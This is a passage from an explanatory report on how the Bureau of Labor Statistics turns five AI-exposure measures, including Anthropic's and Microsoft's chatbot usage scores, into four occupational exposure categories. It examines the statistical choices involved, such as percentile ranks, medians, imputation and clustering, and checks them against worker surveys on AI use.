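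The labels behind the score are also uncertain. Human annotators' agreement on which activities matched a conversation was about 0.51 with one another and about 0.40 with GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on whether the AI had completed a task was lower, and in a later test on other chatbot conversations it was only 0.25 between people. Across activities, completion rates had a correlation above 0.75 with users' thumbs-up ratings, so they are somewhat informative. They vary little between occupations, so errors in them probably matter less than the threshold does.

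### The filter for physical tasks

The Bureau of Labor Statistics used a version of the score that Microsoft's researchers had revised since its first release. The first version used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and did not separate physical from nonphysical tasks. For the revised version, the Bureau also lists GPT-5 and says that the final measure incorporates an AI classification of physical and nonphysical tasks from 2025.

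The filter deals with activities that include both physical and nonphysical tasks, since a chatbot can do only the nonphysical ones itself. The latest version of the paper, published after the Bureau's table, describes how the researchers use the classification to adjust the weights in the AI-action score. They do not adjust the user-goal score, because a chatbot can help a person with physical tasks, for example by explaining how to cook a dish.

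The table compares average scores for some occupation groups in the first and latest versions. The two versions also average the scores using employment data from different years, so the filter may not explain every difference.

| Occupational group | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Information and record clerks | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Communications equipment operators | 0.35 | 0.30 |
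| Computer occupations | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Librarians, curators and archivists | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Cooks and food preparation workers | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The changes are modest and are largest among clerks, operators and librarians. The most physical occupations, which already had low AI-action scores, changed less. The filter also does not remove the strangest results for physical work, because they come from user goals. In the first version, fast-food cooks were at the 4th percentile for AI actions but the 83rd for user goals, and cooks in private households were at the 97th percentile for user goals. Copilot can help with cooking, but most people who ask it for recipes are probably making dinner at home, not working as cooks.

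### Requests from unknown users

Neither company's researchers know a user's occupation. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledged in the first version that it is very difficult, or impossible, to tell whether a Copilot conversation is for work or leisure. A question about a video game could come from a tester, a developer or someone playing it. They decided against guessing whether each one was more likely for work or leisure, because chefs and game testers would then appear to have no use for AI. Instead, they counted every conversation as evidence of what AI can do, whoever had started it.

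This is a reasonable way to measure what AI can help with. Anthropic counts only work-related use, which excludes questions from a home cook but still includes a shopkeeper asking Claude to repair the shop's website.

Matching requests to tasks can also concentrate use in a few general tasks. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations match the O*NET task of editing written materials or documents, though only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that list it. Almost everyone who works in an office edits documents, but O*NET lists the task for only a few occupations, so the matching attributes this use to them.

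The records also miss people who use other products. ChatGPT users do more writing, Claude users do more coding and mathematics, and some professions have specialized tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its usage sources may overrepresent early adopters of particular models. When a task has no requests, the records don't show whether AI is bad at it, employers forbid using AI for it, or nobody has tried.

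The Copilot records are about two years old, which Tomlinson and colleagues call the main limitation of their data, because models have improved dramatically since 2024. Use was already becoming more varied while they collected the conversations. In the first month, 20 user goals accounted for three-quarters of activity, and by the last month that share was spread across 28. Applicability scores also rose as more activities passed the threshold. The cause was probably a change in who was using Copilot, since a separate analysis found that individual users' requests became less varied over the same period. The Claude records, from 2025, are newer but also predate the latest models.

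### Changing only the platform

In *Who Uses AI?* (2026), Michelle Yin and Burhan Ogut tested how much the choice of platform matters by keeping the task ratings fixed and changing the usage data. Yin, of Northwestern University, had also worked on the study in which three AI models rated the same tasks.

Computer and mathematical occupations have 3.4 percent of US jobs, but their tasks match 32 percent of consumer Claude conversations, about nine times their share of employment, and 52 percent of requests from businesses through the API. Food preparation occupations have 8.8 percent of jobs but 0.7 percent of consumer conversations, about one-thirteenth of their share of employment.

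They then examined whether this affects research on jobs. Using 13.1 million yearly records of individual workers from census surveys between 2015 and 2024, they estimated how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. They repeated the estimate with ten versions of the exposure measure, built from successive releases of Claude data and from Copilot data, using the same people and statistical method each time.

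The estimated effect on employment depended on which usage data were used, and the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. With the earliest consumer data from Claude, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much occupations typically differ) was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With the latest data, the fall was 0.22 points.

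Yin and Ogut also compared Anthropic's data on consumer conversations with its data on business requests through the API. Both cover the same family of models and use the same method of matching requests to tasks. In all three releases that separate them, the estimated effect on employment was negative with the consumer data and positive with the API data. The positive estimates were not statistically significant, so the API data are consistent with no effect.

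For some groups of workers, the sign of the estimate also depended on the measure used. For workers under 25, the estimate was positive with a measure modeled on Anthropic's coverage score and negative with the Copilot measure. For workers with disabilities, it was negative with the modeled coverage score and positive with consumer Claude data alone.

### Reweighting to the workforce

To correct for the mismatch, Yin and Ogut divided each occupation's exposure by its representation on the platform:

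representation = share of platform conversations ÷ share of employment

reweighted exposure = exposure ÷ representation

An occupation with 10 percent of conversations and 2 percent of jobs has a representation of 5, so the correction divides its exposure by 5. With the paper's version of the coverage score, the correction reduced the estimated fall in employment by 93 percent, from 0.139 to 0.010 percentage points, and the remaining fall was not statistically significant. With Copilot, it reduced the estimated fall by 42 percent, from 0.191 to 0.110 points. It also weakened the coverage score's link to the Bureau's employment projections by 45 percent.

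They conclude that much of the apparent effect of exposure reflects who uses the platform. The results show that an occupation's usage-based score is not fixed, but there are good reasons to doubt that the reweighted figures are more accurate.

The main problem with dividing by the platform shares is that they are based on the tasks that conversations resemble, not on users' occupations, which nobody recorded. The 32 percent share for computer and mathematical work therefore reflects both who uses Claude and what people find it useful for. If shopkeepers and scientists also ask Claude for code because it writes code well, a high share of coding requests is partly a sign of real exposure, and dividing by it removes some of what the score should measure.

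Yin and Ogut's version of the coverage score also differs from the published one. They describe it as weighting the 2023 ratings by each occupation's share of conversations, whereas Anthropic describes a minimum amount of use, above which more conversations make no difference. The two versions rank occupations differently. Customer service representatives are second in Anthropic's list, but in Yin and Ogut's, reweighting moves them up 145 places, so they must have started at 146th or lower. The 93 percent reduction may therefore overstate the problem for the score that the Bureau used.

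Reweighting also moves large occupations up the ranking. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers come out at the top, while statistical assistants fall 340 places. This helps an agency find where the most workers are affected, but it is less useful to a student comparing two occupations, because hiring more cashiers does not make a cashier's work more exposed.

The estimated employment effects are also poor evidence of what AI did to jobs, because for six of the ten measures, employment in more and less exposed occupations was already following different trends before 2022. Comparing the estimates is still a fair test of whether the measures are interchangeable, and it shows that they are not.

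Another result in the study may matter more for the Bureau's categories, because they depend on ranks. Occupations ranked similarly overall in the earliest and latest releases of consumer Claude data, which were fourteen months apart, with a correlation of 0.85. But 41.8 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking, and 4.4 percent moved by at least two quarters. A thresholded score such as Anthropic's may be steadier than these raw shares, but occupations near a boundary could still change category from one data release to another.

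The choice of weights could also affect who gets retraining money. Yin and Ogut simulated a $10 billion retraining fund allocated by exposure ranking. With platform weights, $3.87 billion went to occupations with above-median pay in which more than 60 percent of workers had at least a bachelor's degree. With workforce weights, that money shifted towards middle-wage occupations.

The published scores also differ in how they relate to pay. Workers in the top quarter for coverage in the Anthropic study earned 47 percent more on average than workers with zero coverage. Tomlinson and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.13) between applicability and pay, partly because sales and office jobs score high but often pay little. The calculations are different, but they suggest that a ranking based only on Claude's records would make AI look more like a concern of well-paid professionals than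 a ranking based on Copilot's would.

### The value of the logs

Usage records are better evidence when a score is high than when it is low. If a task passes Anthropic's minimum, people are using Claude for it in work-related contexts, regardless of how raters judged it in 2023. A low score could mean that AI cannot do the task, but it could also mean that the people who do it use something else or appear too rarely in the records.

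The records also contain far more detail than surveys of workers, which often have too few respondents to give reliable figures for a single occupation. Yin and Ogut do not want researchers to abandon the records, which they consider informative about how intensively each platform's active users use AI for particular tasks. They recommend reporting results with and without reweighting and checking them against other platforms.

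The logs can also reveal mistakes in the theoretical ratings. Microsoft's scores mostly agree with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues (the correlation is 0.73), but Tomlinson and colleagues found signs that the 2023 ratings underestimated AI's relevance to proofreaders and software developers. The first version of their paper also gave market research analysts as an example, and that occupation is rated much higher in Mouchel and colleagues' newer ratings. Two quite different methods therefore suggest that the 2023 ratings were too low for market research analysts.

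Finally, the records show how people use AI, which a rating of whether AI could save time does not. For example, Anthropic increasingly sees the main tasks of customer service representatives in its API traffic, which comes from companies that have built Claude into their own software.

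## How five scores become four categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses only the order in which each of its five sources ranks occupations, because the sources' scores mean different things and can't simply be averaged. For example, computer programmers score 75 percent on Anthropic's measure, while the highest average among the smaller occupational groups in Microsoft's study is 0.38. The Bureau reduces each occupation's five ranks to two numbers, one for theoretical exposure and one for usage, and groups occupations whose two numbers are similar.

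### One list of occupations

The Bureau has its own list of 831 occupations, which follows the 2018 SOC, and it first matches each source to that list. Not all the sources use the same list. For example, Felten and colleagues ranked 774 occupations, and O*NET divides some official occupations into several finer ones.

The matching relies on crosswalks, tables that link the codes of one list to those of another. A crosswalk works well when an occupation has only changed its code, but less well when a new edition has split the occupation. The 2018 edition split the old occupation of web developer into web developers and web and digital interface designers. A source that uses the older list has one score for both, even if AI is much better at writing a website's code than at planning its layout. When a source has several scores for one of the Bureau's occupations, someone must decide how to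 combine them. The Bureau does not describe its rules for these cases, but it warns that the crosswalks can affect an occupation's category.

### Percentile ranks

Next, the Bureau replaces each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations in the same source with a strictly lower score. This puts all five sources on a scale from 0 to 1. Six invented occupations with usage-based scores show how it works:

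| Score | Occupations with a lower score | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |

The fourth occupation's score is almost zero, but its rank is 0.50 because half of the occupations are tied below it. The much larger gap between 0.02 and 0.30 adds only 0.17 to the rank. Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a tiny change in score can move an occupation past dozens of others where many have similar scores.

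Ties matter most for Anthropic's coverage score, because occupations with 30 percent of US workers score zero on it. The Bureau gives all of these occupations a rank of 0. If they also make up about 30 percent of occupations, an occupation with the slightest coverage has a rank of about 0.30. Statisticians often give tied items the average of their positions, which would put the zeros at about 0.15.

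The same rule lowers ranks at the top of a scale. When Eloundou and colleagues gave full credit for software that somebody could build, GPT-4 rated every task in 86 occupations as exposed. Those occupations tie for the top score, so they all share a rank of roughly 0.9.

An occupation's rank also depends on how finely the official list divides the workforce, because every occupation counts once, however many workers it has. Suppose a list has ten occupations with different scores, and five of them score lower than a certain occupation, giving it a rank of 0.50. If a new edition splits the highest-scoring occupation into six, the list has fifteen occupations, and the same five are now a third of it. The rank drops to 0.33, though neither the work nor AI has changed. The real list has more than thirty separate occupations for college and university teachers, one for each subject or group of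 subjects, and several of the five sources probably give them similar scores. The Bureau includes the set of occupations among the choices its categories depend on.

### Six ranks from one study

Eloundou and colleagues have six measures, three from human raters and three from GPT-4. The Bureau takes the median of an occupation's ranks on these measures, which is halfway between the third and fourth when the six ranks are sorted by size.

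If an occupation's rank rises steadily as tasks that need extra software get more credit, its two half-credit ranks tend to fall in the middle. A hypothetical occupation might rank at 0.35 and 0.40 with no credit, 0.66 and 0.70 with half credit, and 0.80 and 0.84 with full credit. Its median rank would be 0.68, halfway between the two half-credit ranks.

If people and GPT-4 disagree about the whole occupation, however, the median can fall between their ratings. For example, if the human ratings rank it at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and GPT-4's rank it at 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the median is 0.60, which none of the six measures supports. The Bureau could have avoided this by using only one of the six, but it would then have had to choose between the human and GPT-4 ratings and decide how much weight to give software that did not yet exist.

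### Filling the gaps

The Bureau of Labor Statistics needed 4,155 ranks, one from each of five sources for each of 831 occupations. The sources supplied 3,944, and the Bureau imputed, or estimated, the other 211. Each estimate used the occupation's ranks in the other sources and its major group in the SOC.

The 211 estimates are only 5 percent of all the ranks, but they are concentrated in 75 occupations, or 9 percent of the list. These occupations lacked an average of 2.8 of their five ranks. At least 21 must have lacked three or more for the total to reach 211, so most of the ranks behind their categories are estimates. They probably include many of the catch-all occupations whose titles end in "all other", since O*NET often doesn't describe their work in detail.

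The Bureau does not say what kind of statistical model it used. Any model that fills in missing data will tend to make an occupation look more typical of its group, and its sources more consistent, than they are. For example, if an unusual office job ranks high in two theoretical sources and has no usage data, the model will estimate about as much AI use for it as for other office jobs with similar theoretical ranks, even if the job depends on confidential files that nobody may upload. Leaving out the 75 occupations would have avoided this problem, but a student looking one of them up would have found no category.

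### Two occupations worked through

Once every occupation has five ranks, the Bureau calculates two medians for each. The theoretical number is the median of the ranks from Felten et al., Eloundou et al. and Eisfeldt et al. The usage number is the median of the ranks from Anthropic and Microsoft.

Two invented occupations show the calculation. A travel brochure writer spends most of the day on work that people often give to chatbots, and all five sources score the occupation near the top. A prescription clerk checks and authorizes refills for a pharmacy chain. An LLM could speed up much of the clerk's work, but privacy rules keep that work inside the pharmacy's own software, so none of the clerk's tasks has enough Claude use to count.

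| Step | Brochure writer | Prescription clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou, human ratings (no, half and full credit) | 0.94, 0.92, 0.88 | 0.58, 0.80, 0.86 |
| Eloundou, GPT-4's ratings (no, half and full credit) | 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.66, 0.84, 0.90 |
| Eloundou, median of the six | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Felten | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Eisfeldt | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| **Theoretical number** | **0.89** | **0.82** |
| Anthropic | 0.90 | 0 |
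| Microsoft | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| **Usage number** | **0.92** | **0.32** |

The two occupations are almost equally exposed in theory, but their usage numbers are far apart. The usage number is the median of two values, which is the same as their average, so the clerk's zero for Claude use and 0.64 Copilot rank give a usage number of 0.32. Because every rank is below 1, an occupation with a zero for Claude use always has a usage number below 0.5, however often Copilot users ask about its work.

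Neither number is itself a percentile rank. The clerk's theoretical number of 0.82 is the middle of three ranks, so it does not mean that 82 percent of occupations have a lower theoretical number.

### From pairs of numbers to four groups

Each occupation can be plotted as a point on a square chart, with the theoretical number along the bottom and the usage number up the side. The brochure writer is in the top right corner, and the prescription clerk is at the right, below the middle. The Bureau divides the 831 points into four groups with a clustering algorithm, which puts nearby points in the same group. It does not name the algorithm.

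One common kind of clustering algorithm starts with four provisional centers on the chart. It assigns each occupation to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of the occupations assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until no occupation changes groups. The boundaries, such as where "very high" begins, therefore depend on the positions of the occupations rather than on cutoffs set in advance. Someone still has to choose the number of groups, and most such methods can produce three or six as easily as four.

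Suppose the procedure ended with the four centers in this table. They are invented because the Bureau's description of its method gives no centers or boundaries. The last two columns show how far each occupation is from each center on the chart.

| Category | Center (theoretical, usage) | Distance from brochure writer | Distance from prescription clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.15, 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.69 |
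| Moderate | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| High | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Very high | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

The brochure writer is clearly in the very high category. The clerk is far from the center of the high category but belongs there because the other centers are even farther away. A typical occupation in that category would have two middling-to-high numbers, while the clerk has one very high number and one fairly low one.

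With these centers, the category depends only on the average of the two numbers. The clerk's average is 0.57. An occupation with 0.57 on both numbers has the same average, and so does one with a theoretical number of 0.32 and a usage number of 0.82, where people use AI far more than the raters expected. A career counselor might give quite different advice about these three occupations, but they all get the same category.

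The Bureau's actual centers may not lie along a diagonal. Occupations like the clerk's, with high theoretical exposure and little recorded use, could be numerous enough to form their own group, which the Bureau would then have had to choose to call "moderate" or "high". Its definitions of "low" and "very high" do not show what occupations in the middle two groups have in common.

### How much each source counts

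The five sources also do not have equal influence. If the clerk's Claude rank rose from 0 to 0.40, the usage number would rise by half as much, to 0.52. Changes in the Copilot rank also count by half. The theoretical number equals the middle of its three ranks, so a change in either of the other two has no effect unless it passes the middle one. If the clerk's rank from Felten and colleagues fell from 0.78 to 0.10, the theoretical number would stay at 0.82.

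The median of three values always lies between any two of them. If an occupation ranks at 0.80 in Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and at 0.84 in those of Eisfeldt and colleagues, the theoretical number must be between 0.80 and 0.84, whatever Felten and colleagues found. This is true of any two of the sources, but it matters most for these two because they share a test and a list of tasks, so their ranks are more likely to be close. Felten and colleagues' ranks therefore affect the number mainly when the other two ranks differ.

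People usually take a median to keep one bad measurement from distorting the result, which works well when the sources' errors are independent. When two of the three sources are closely related, the median can discard the independent one even when it is right. The Bureau could instead have averaged the two related sources, then averaged the result with Felten and colleagues' rank. If that rank was 0.40 in the example above, this method would give 0.61, while the median gives 0.80. It is hard to say which is more accurate, because Felten and colleagues' survey has its own weaknesses and included no questions about LLMs doing particular tasks.

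The usage number has no such protection against a bad measurement, because half of any error in either source carries over into it. Paralegals are a likely example, since legal work is rare in the Copilot records. If this gives them a Copilot rank of 0.10, their usage number can be at most 0.55, even if they have the highest coverage of any occupation in Anthropic's data. Their theoretical ranks are probably too low as well, so their category is more likely to be too low than too high.

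### One test in three sources

The Bureau's table draws on five sets of researchers, but they did not work independently. The Bureau's summary of its sources shows what they have in common:

| Source | What it took from O*NET | Year of O*NET data | Who or what made the ratings | Uses the 2023 time-halving test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | 2020 | Survey respondents | No |
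| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | 2023 | People who knew LLMs well, and GPT-4 | Yes |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Tasks | 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes |
| Anthropic | Tasks | 2023 | Claude | Yes, to filter tasks |
| Microsoft | Work activities | 2024 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | No |

Three of the five scores share a test, and four rely on language models to rate or classify the work. The Bureau warns that such results depend on which model is used and what instructions it is given.

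Because Anthropic filters tasks by the 2023 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, a mistake in those ratings can lower both of an occupation's numbers. Suppose a video archivist spends the day describing and cataloging footage. The 2023 raters had to assume an AI that could not take in video, so they rated most of the archivist's tasks as not exposed. The archivist's ranks might be:

- Felten and colleagues: 0.70
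- Eloundou and colleagues: 0.15
- Eisfeldt and colleagues: 0.20
- Anthropic: 0, because the filter excludes the tasks
- Microsoft: 0.80

Archivists have a theoretical number of 0.20 and a usage number of 0.40. Both sources that do not use the test rank them at 0.70 or higher, but the invented centers above would put them in the moderate category, near the low one.

This is close to a worst case, because Anthropic's filter has excluded little Claude use so far. The Bureau's decision to keep theory and usage separate also helps. If it had taken a single median of all five ranks, the three sources that share the test would have been a majority, and the archivist's median would have been 0.20. With two separate numbers, Microsoft's score always makes up half of one of them.

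The two usage sources may also share errors. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that measures built from chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities that span many occupations. If this happens in both the Claude and Copilot data, occupations whose O*NET descriptions list a lot of general writing, explaining and researching will rank too high in both, and averaging the two will not correct the error.

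A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. If two sources have errors of the same typical size, and *r* is the correlation between those errors, then:

typical error of the average = typical error of one source × √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2)

If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and averaging reduces the typical error by 29 percent. If *r* is 0.8, averaging reduces it by only 5 percent, so the second source adds very little. Nobody knows the true *r* for Claude and Copilot, because calculating it would require knowing every occupation's correct rank. Anthropic and Microsoft have different users, match conversations to different O*NET lists and set different thresholds, which should help keep *r* down.

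Agreement among the five sources is weaker evidence than it appears, particularly among Eloundou, Eisfeldt and Anthropic. An occupation that ranks high in both Microsoft's scores and those of Felten and colleagues has support from two sources with little in common apart from O*NET.

### Occupations near a boundary

Clustering always produces boundaries, and occupations just on either side of one can be nearly identical. If the prescription clerk had a Copilot rank of 0.44 instead of 0.64, the usage number would be 0.22, and with the invented centers the clerk would barely fall in the moderate category.

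Now suppose one of the clerk's tasks, which had 99 work-related observations in the Claude data, gets one more from a single request by someone who may never have worked in a pharmacy. The task reaches Anthropic's minimum of 100, and the clerk's coverage rises from zero to a few percent. If 30 percent of occupations have zero coverage, the clerk's Claude rank rises from 0 to about 0.30 and the usage number from 0.22 to 0.37, which moves the clerk into the high category.

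Most changes of category would need more than this, but ranks based on usage move a lot. Yin and Ogut found that about two-fifths of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking between two releases of consumer Claude data. The Bureau's method would reduce the effect of such moves, because the Claude rank is only half of the usage number and the theoretical number stays the same. Occupations already close to a boundary could still change category.

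New data can also change an occupation's category even if its own scores stay the same, because the algorithm may draw the boundaries differently when many other occupations' scores change. A fixed cutoff, such as an average of 0.75 for "very high", would avoid this problem, but it would be just as arbitrary and would also separate occupations that are nearly alike.

The Bureau's description of its method doesn't include how far each occupation is from the nearest category boundary, which would be the most useful addition for readers. Without that measure, a difference of one category between two occupations may mean very little, though a difference between "low" and "very high" is much less likely to be an accident of the method.

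### Which occupations are in which category

The very high category contains 206 detailed occupations, according to TechInformed. That is 24.8 percent of the 831, almost exactly a quarter. Clustering does not guarantee groups of equal size, but percentile ranks spread occupations fairly evenly over each scale, which makes similar sizes more likely.

The same calculation could also put about a quarter of occupations in the top group if it used AI from 2019 or 2035, so the figure is not evidence that a quarter of US occupations are very highly exposed to AI.

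The figure also does not mean that a quarter of workers are in the category, because occupations vary in size. Customer service representatives are one of the 206 occupations, and TechInformed reports that a projected 5 percent fall in their employment amounts to 141,800 jobs. This implies the occupation has about 2.8 million jobs, many times more than some others on the list.

Customer service representatives also show how an occupation gets into the top category. They have the second-highest coverage in Anthropic's study, and their group, information and record clerks, has one of the higher averages in Microsoft's. Because they rank high in both usage sources, they avoid the low average that keeps prescription clerks out of the top category.

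The known examples at each end come from quite different parts of the workforce:

| Category | Occupation | Major group |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Web developers | Computer and mathematical |
| Very high | Customer service representatives | Office and administrative support |
| Very high | Personal financial advisors | Business and financial operations |
| Low | Firefighters | Protective service |
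| Low | Dental hygienists | Healthcare practitioners and technical |
| Low | Maids and housekeeping cleaners | Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance |

Dental hygienists and financial advisors, both Nordqvist's examples, are perhaps the least expected. Exposure generally rises with pay, and dental hygiene is a fairly well-paid, licensed occupation, yet it is in the same category as cleaning hotel rooms. This is because hygienists spend most of their day working in patients' mouths, which a chatbot cannot do.

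The five sources rate abilities, tasks and activities one by one, and LLMs can help financial advisors research investments, explain options and draft plans. Clients also want a person they trust with their savings, which might make advisors seem safer than web developers. None of the sources can give that trust extra weight, even if the advisor would have no other work without it.

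## How far other rankings and worker surveys agree

Researchers have published many more exposure measures than the five the Bureau combined, so a different choice could have produced a different list. Most rankings of exposure to language models put the same kinds of occupations at the bottom but differ more at the top. Worker surveys broadly support these rankings but contradict them for some large occupations.

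### Agreement at the bottom of the list

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, compared seven measures of AI exposure in *Labor Market AI Exposure: What Do We Know?* (February 2026) and found that they agree on the least exposed jobs but disagree more about the most exposed ones. This makes sense because chatbots cannot do manual work such as laying roof tiles, however researchers score exposure. The ranking of office jobs depends much more on researchers' choices, such as how much to count software that nobody has built yet.

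Figures in Yu's *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) also suggest close agreement on physical work. Yu looked for occupations with worse working conditions (such as hazards, dirt and repetition) than the median occupation, but no higher AI exposure. 300 occupations qualified using Eloundou and colleagues' scores, and 315 using Felten and colleagues'. The two lists shared 286 occupations, including construction laborers, truck drivers and nursing assistants.

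*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compares several exposure measures and finds that they also tend to show exposure rising with pay.

Measuring exposure to a different technology makes a much larger difference. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) found that the occupations most exposed to robots are largely those least exposed to language models. If the Bureau had given robots as much weight as chatbots, it would probably have moved many manual occupations out of the low category.

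A different theory of which tasks are hard for AI can also reverse the ranking. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Its index correlates negatively with several older ones, including one by Felten and colleagues.

Studies also disagree on whether the choice of AI model affects the order. Two of the studies that repeated the 2023 ratings with newer models, or asked such models a related question, got rankings close to the original. But in the study where three leading models applied the 2023 test, "their rankings barely correlate with each other," according to Northwestern University's article *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* The order may therefore depend more on the model than the other two studies suggest.

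### What a high correlation can hide

Three of the Bureau's other sources have fairly high correlations with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The figures come from Yu, Tomlinson and colleagues and Mouchel and colleagues:

| Compared with Eloundou and colleagues | Correlation | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 0.83 | O*NET |
| Microsoft's applicability score | 0.73 | O*NET |
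| Anthropic's coverage score | 0.64 | O*NET and the 2023 ratings |

The three correlations are not strictly comparable. For example, Yu used GPT-4's ratings with half credit for extra software, while Tomlinson and colleagues used human ratings of direct exposure and gave large occupations more weight. The measures in each pair are also not fully independent. Anthropic's score uses the 2023 ratings as a filter, yet it has the lowest correlation of the three. One likely reason is that many occupations tie at zero coverage. Its rank correlation, which uses only the order of occupations, is 0.70.

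A correlation of 0.83 still leaves a lot of room for disagreement. If *r* is the correlation between two measures, and they have a roughly straight-line relationship, then:

spread left in one measure among occupations that tie on the other = √(1 − *r*²) × its full spread

When two measures have a correlation of 0.83, occupations with the same score on one still have 56 percent of the usual spread on the other. When the correlation is 0.73, they have 68 percent.

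The very high category contains about a quarter of occupations. If two rankings' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.83, about 30 percent of the occupations in the top quarter of one ranking fall outside the top quarter of the other. With a correlation of 0.73, about 38 percent do. In a category of 206 occupations, roughly 60 or 80 would drop out. The Bureau's list should vary less than this because it combines five sources, but a single correlation is poor evidence that any particular occupation belongs in its category.

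CNC tool programmers, who write instructions for computer-controlled cutting machines, have the seventh-highest score in the first version of Microsoft's study, above journalists and data scientists, but Eloundou and colleagues' human raters scored them much lower. Tomlinson and colleagues think those raters may have missed some potential uses of AI, which is plausible for an occupation that combines programming with factory work. But Microsoft's score could be too high, because its method counts what Copilot can do for programmers in general towards the score of every occupation that involves programming.

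Errors like these partly cancel out in larger groups. When Tomlinson and colleagues averaged the scores within the 22 major groups, the correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.91. Almost any of these measures can therefore be used to compare the exposure of office work and construction, but they are less reliable for a single occupation.

Findings about the labor market sometimes depend on which exposure measure researchers use. The Economic Innovation Group repeated its analysis with five measures from four papers and got similar findings each time. Using two closely related exposure measures, one by Eloundou and colleagues and one by Felten and colleagues, Yu found that more exposed occupations had better working conditions. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, training and pay, the link remained statistically significant only with the measure by Felten and colleagues.

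### Asking workers directly

Surveys can record whether people in an occupation say they use AI in their jobs, which neither ratings nor company records show. Bick and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt University and Harvard University, have built two indexes from such a survey. One gives the share of workers in each occupation who use generative AI for their jobs. The other gives the share of people doing a particular task who use generative AI for it. The St. Louis Fed published a summary in September 2026.

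The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The indexes combine four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, with 13,920 workers. Respondents belong to a commercial survey panel and receive a small payment. The panel is not a random sample, so the researchers chose respondents to match the country on characteristics such as age, education and income, then weighted the answers to correct the remaining differences.

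Nobody could answer questions about all of O*NET's roughly 2,000 detailed work activities, so the survey narrows them down:

1. The respondent types a job title, which the survey matches to an official occupation.
2. The survey shows the ten activities that O*NET's ratings suggest are most important in that occupation.
3. The respondent selects the ones that are part of the job, 4.7 on average.
4. People who use AI at work then mark the activities that it regularly helps them with.

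Bick and colleagues describe the use of AI as widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use it in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40 percent. Rates are lower for single tasks. Fewer than 3 percent of tasks have a rate above 50 percent, and the highest is 61.3 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. No respondents reported using AI to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients.

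In May 2026, 45 percent of all workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which follows the same survey, puts the share at 40.5 percent in August. With about 3,500 workers in a typical round, chance would rarely produce a drop this large. Either fewer people were using AI at work that summer or the rounds are less comparable than they appear.

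### How well exposure predicts use

Bick and colleagues compared the occupation index with six exposure scores. Four came from two of the Bureau's sources. The other two were Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2018 measure of exposure to machine learning and Webb's 2020 measure, which compares job tasks with the text of patents.

| Exposure score | Correlation with reported use |
|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 0.73 |
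| Eloundou and colleagues, full credit for extra software | 0.70 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, half credit | 0.63 |
| Webb | 0.48 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, no credit | 0.21 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.08 |

The oldest of the Bureau's five sources, which uses ratings gig workers made before ChatGPT existed, predicts use best. It often has little influence on the Bureau's theoretical number because the other two theoretical sources use the same test. The score that gives no credit for extra software predicts use poorly, yet two of the Bureau's six measures from Eloundou and colleagues are scored this way.

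People are more likely to use AI in the occupations that most of these scores rate as exposed, which is some evidence that the scores are informative. Even the score most closely correlated with use explains only about half of the variation in use between occupations. The correlations don't show which measure is best, because using AI for any part of a job is different from being able to use it for many parts.

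Bick and colleagues also used the full-credit scores to predict each occupation's rate of use. Some of the largest errors were:

| Occupation | Workers who use AI | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% | 55.1% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
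| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |

Clerical occupations use AI much less than predicted. The researchers suggest that confidential records, fixed procedures and limited technical skills may limit its use. Many of the occupations that use it more than predicted give workers more freedom over how they do their jobs. For computer scientists, part of the error probably comes from the calculation itself. Among the 20 occupations with the largest errors, four share the highest prediction, 61.0 percent, so this seems to be the maximum for a fully exposed occupation. Any occupation with a rate of 80 percent would then exceed its prediction, even if it were fully exposed.

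The survey supports some of the Bureau's labels. Personal financial advisors are in the very high category, and 79.7 percent of them use AI. Maids and housekeeping cleaners are in the low category, and 11.3 percent do.

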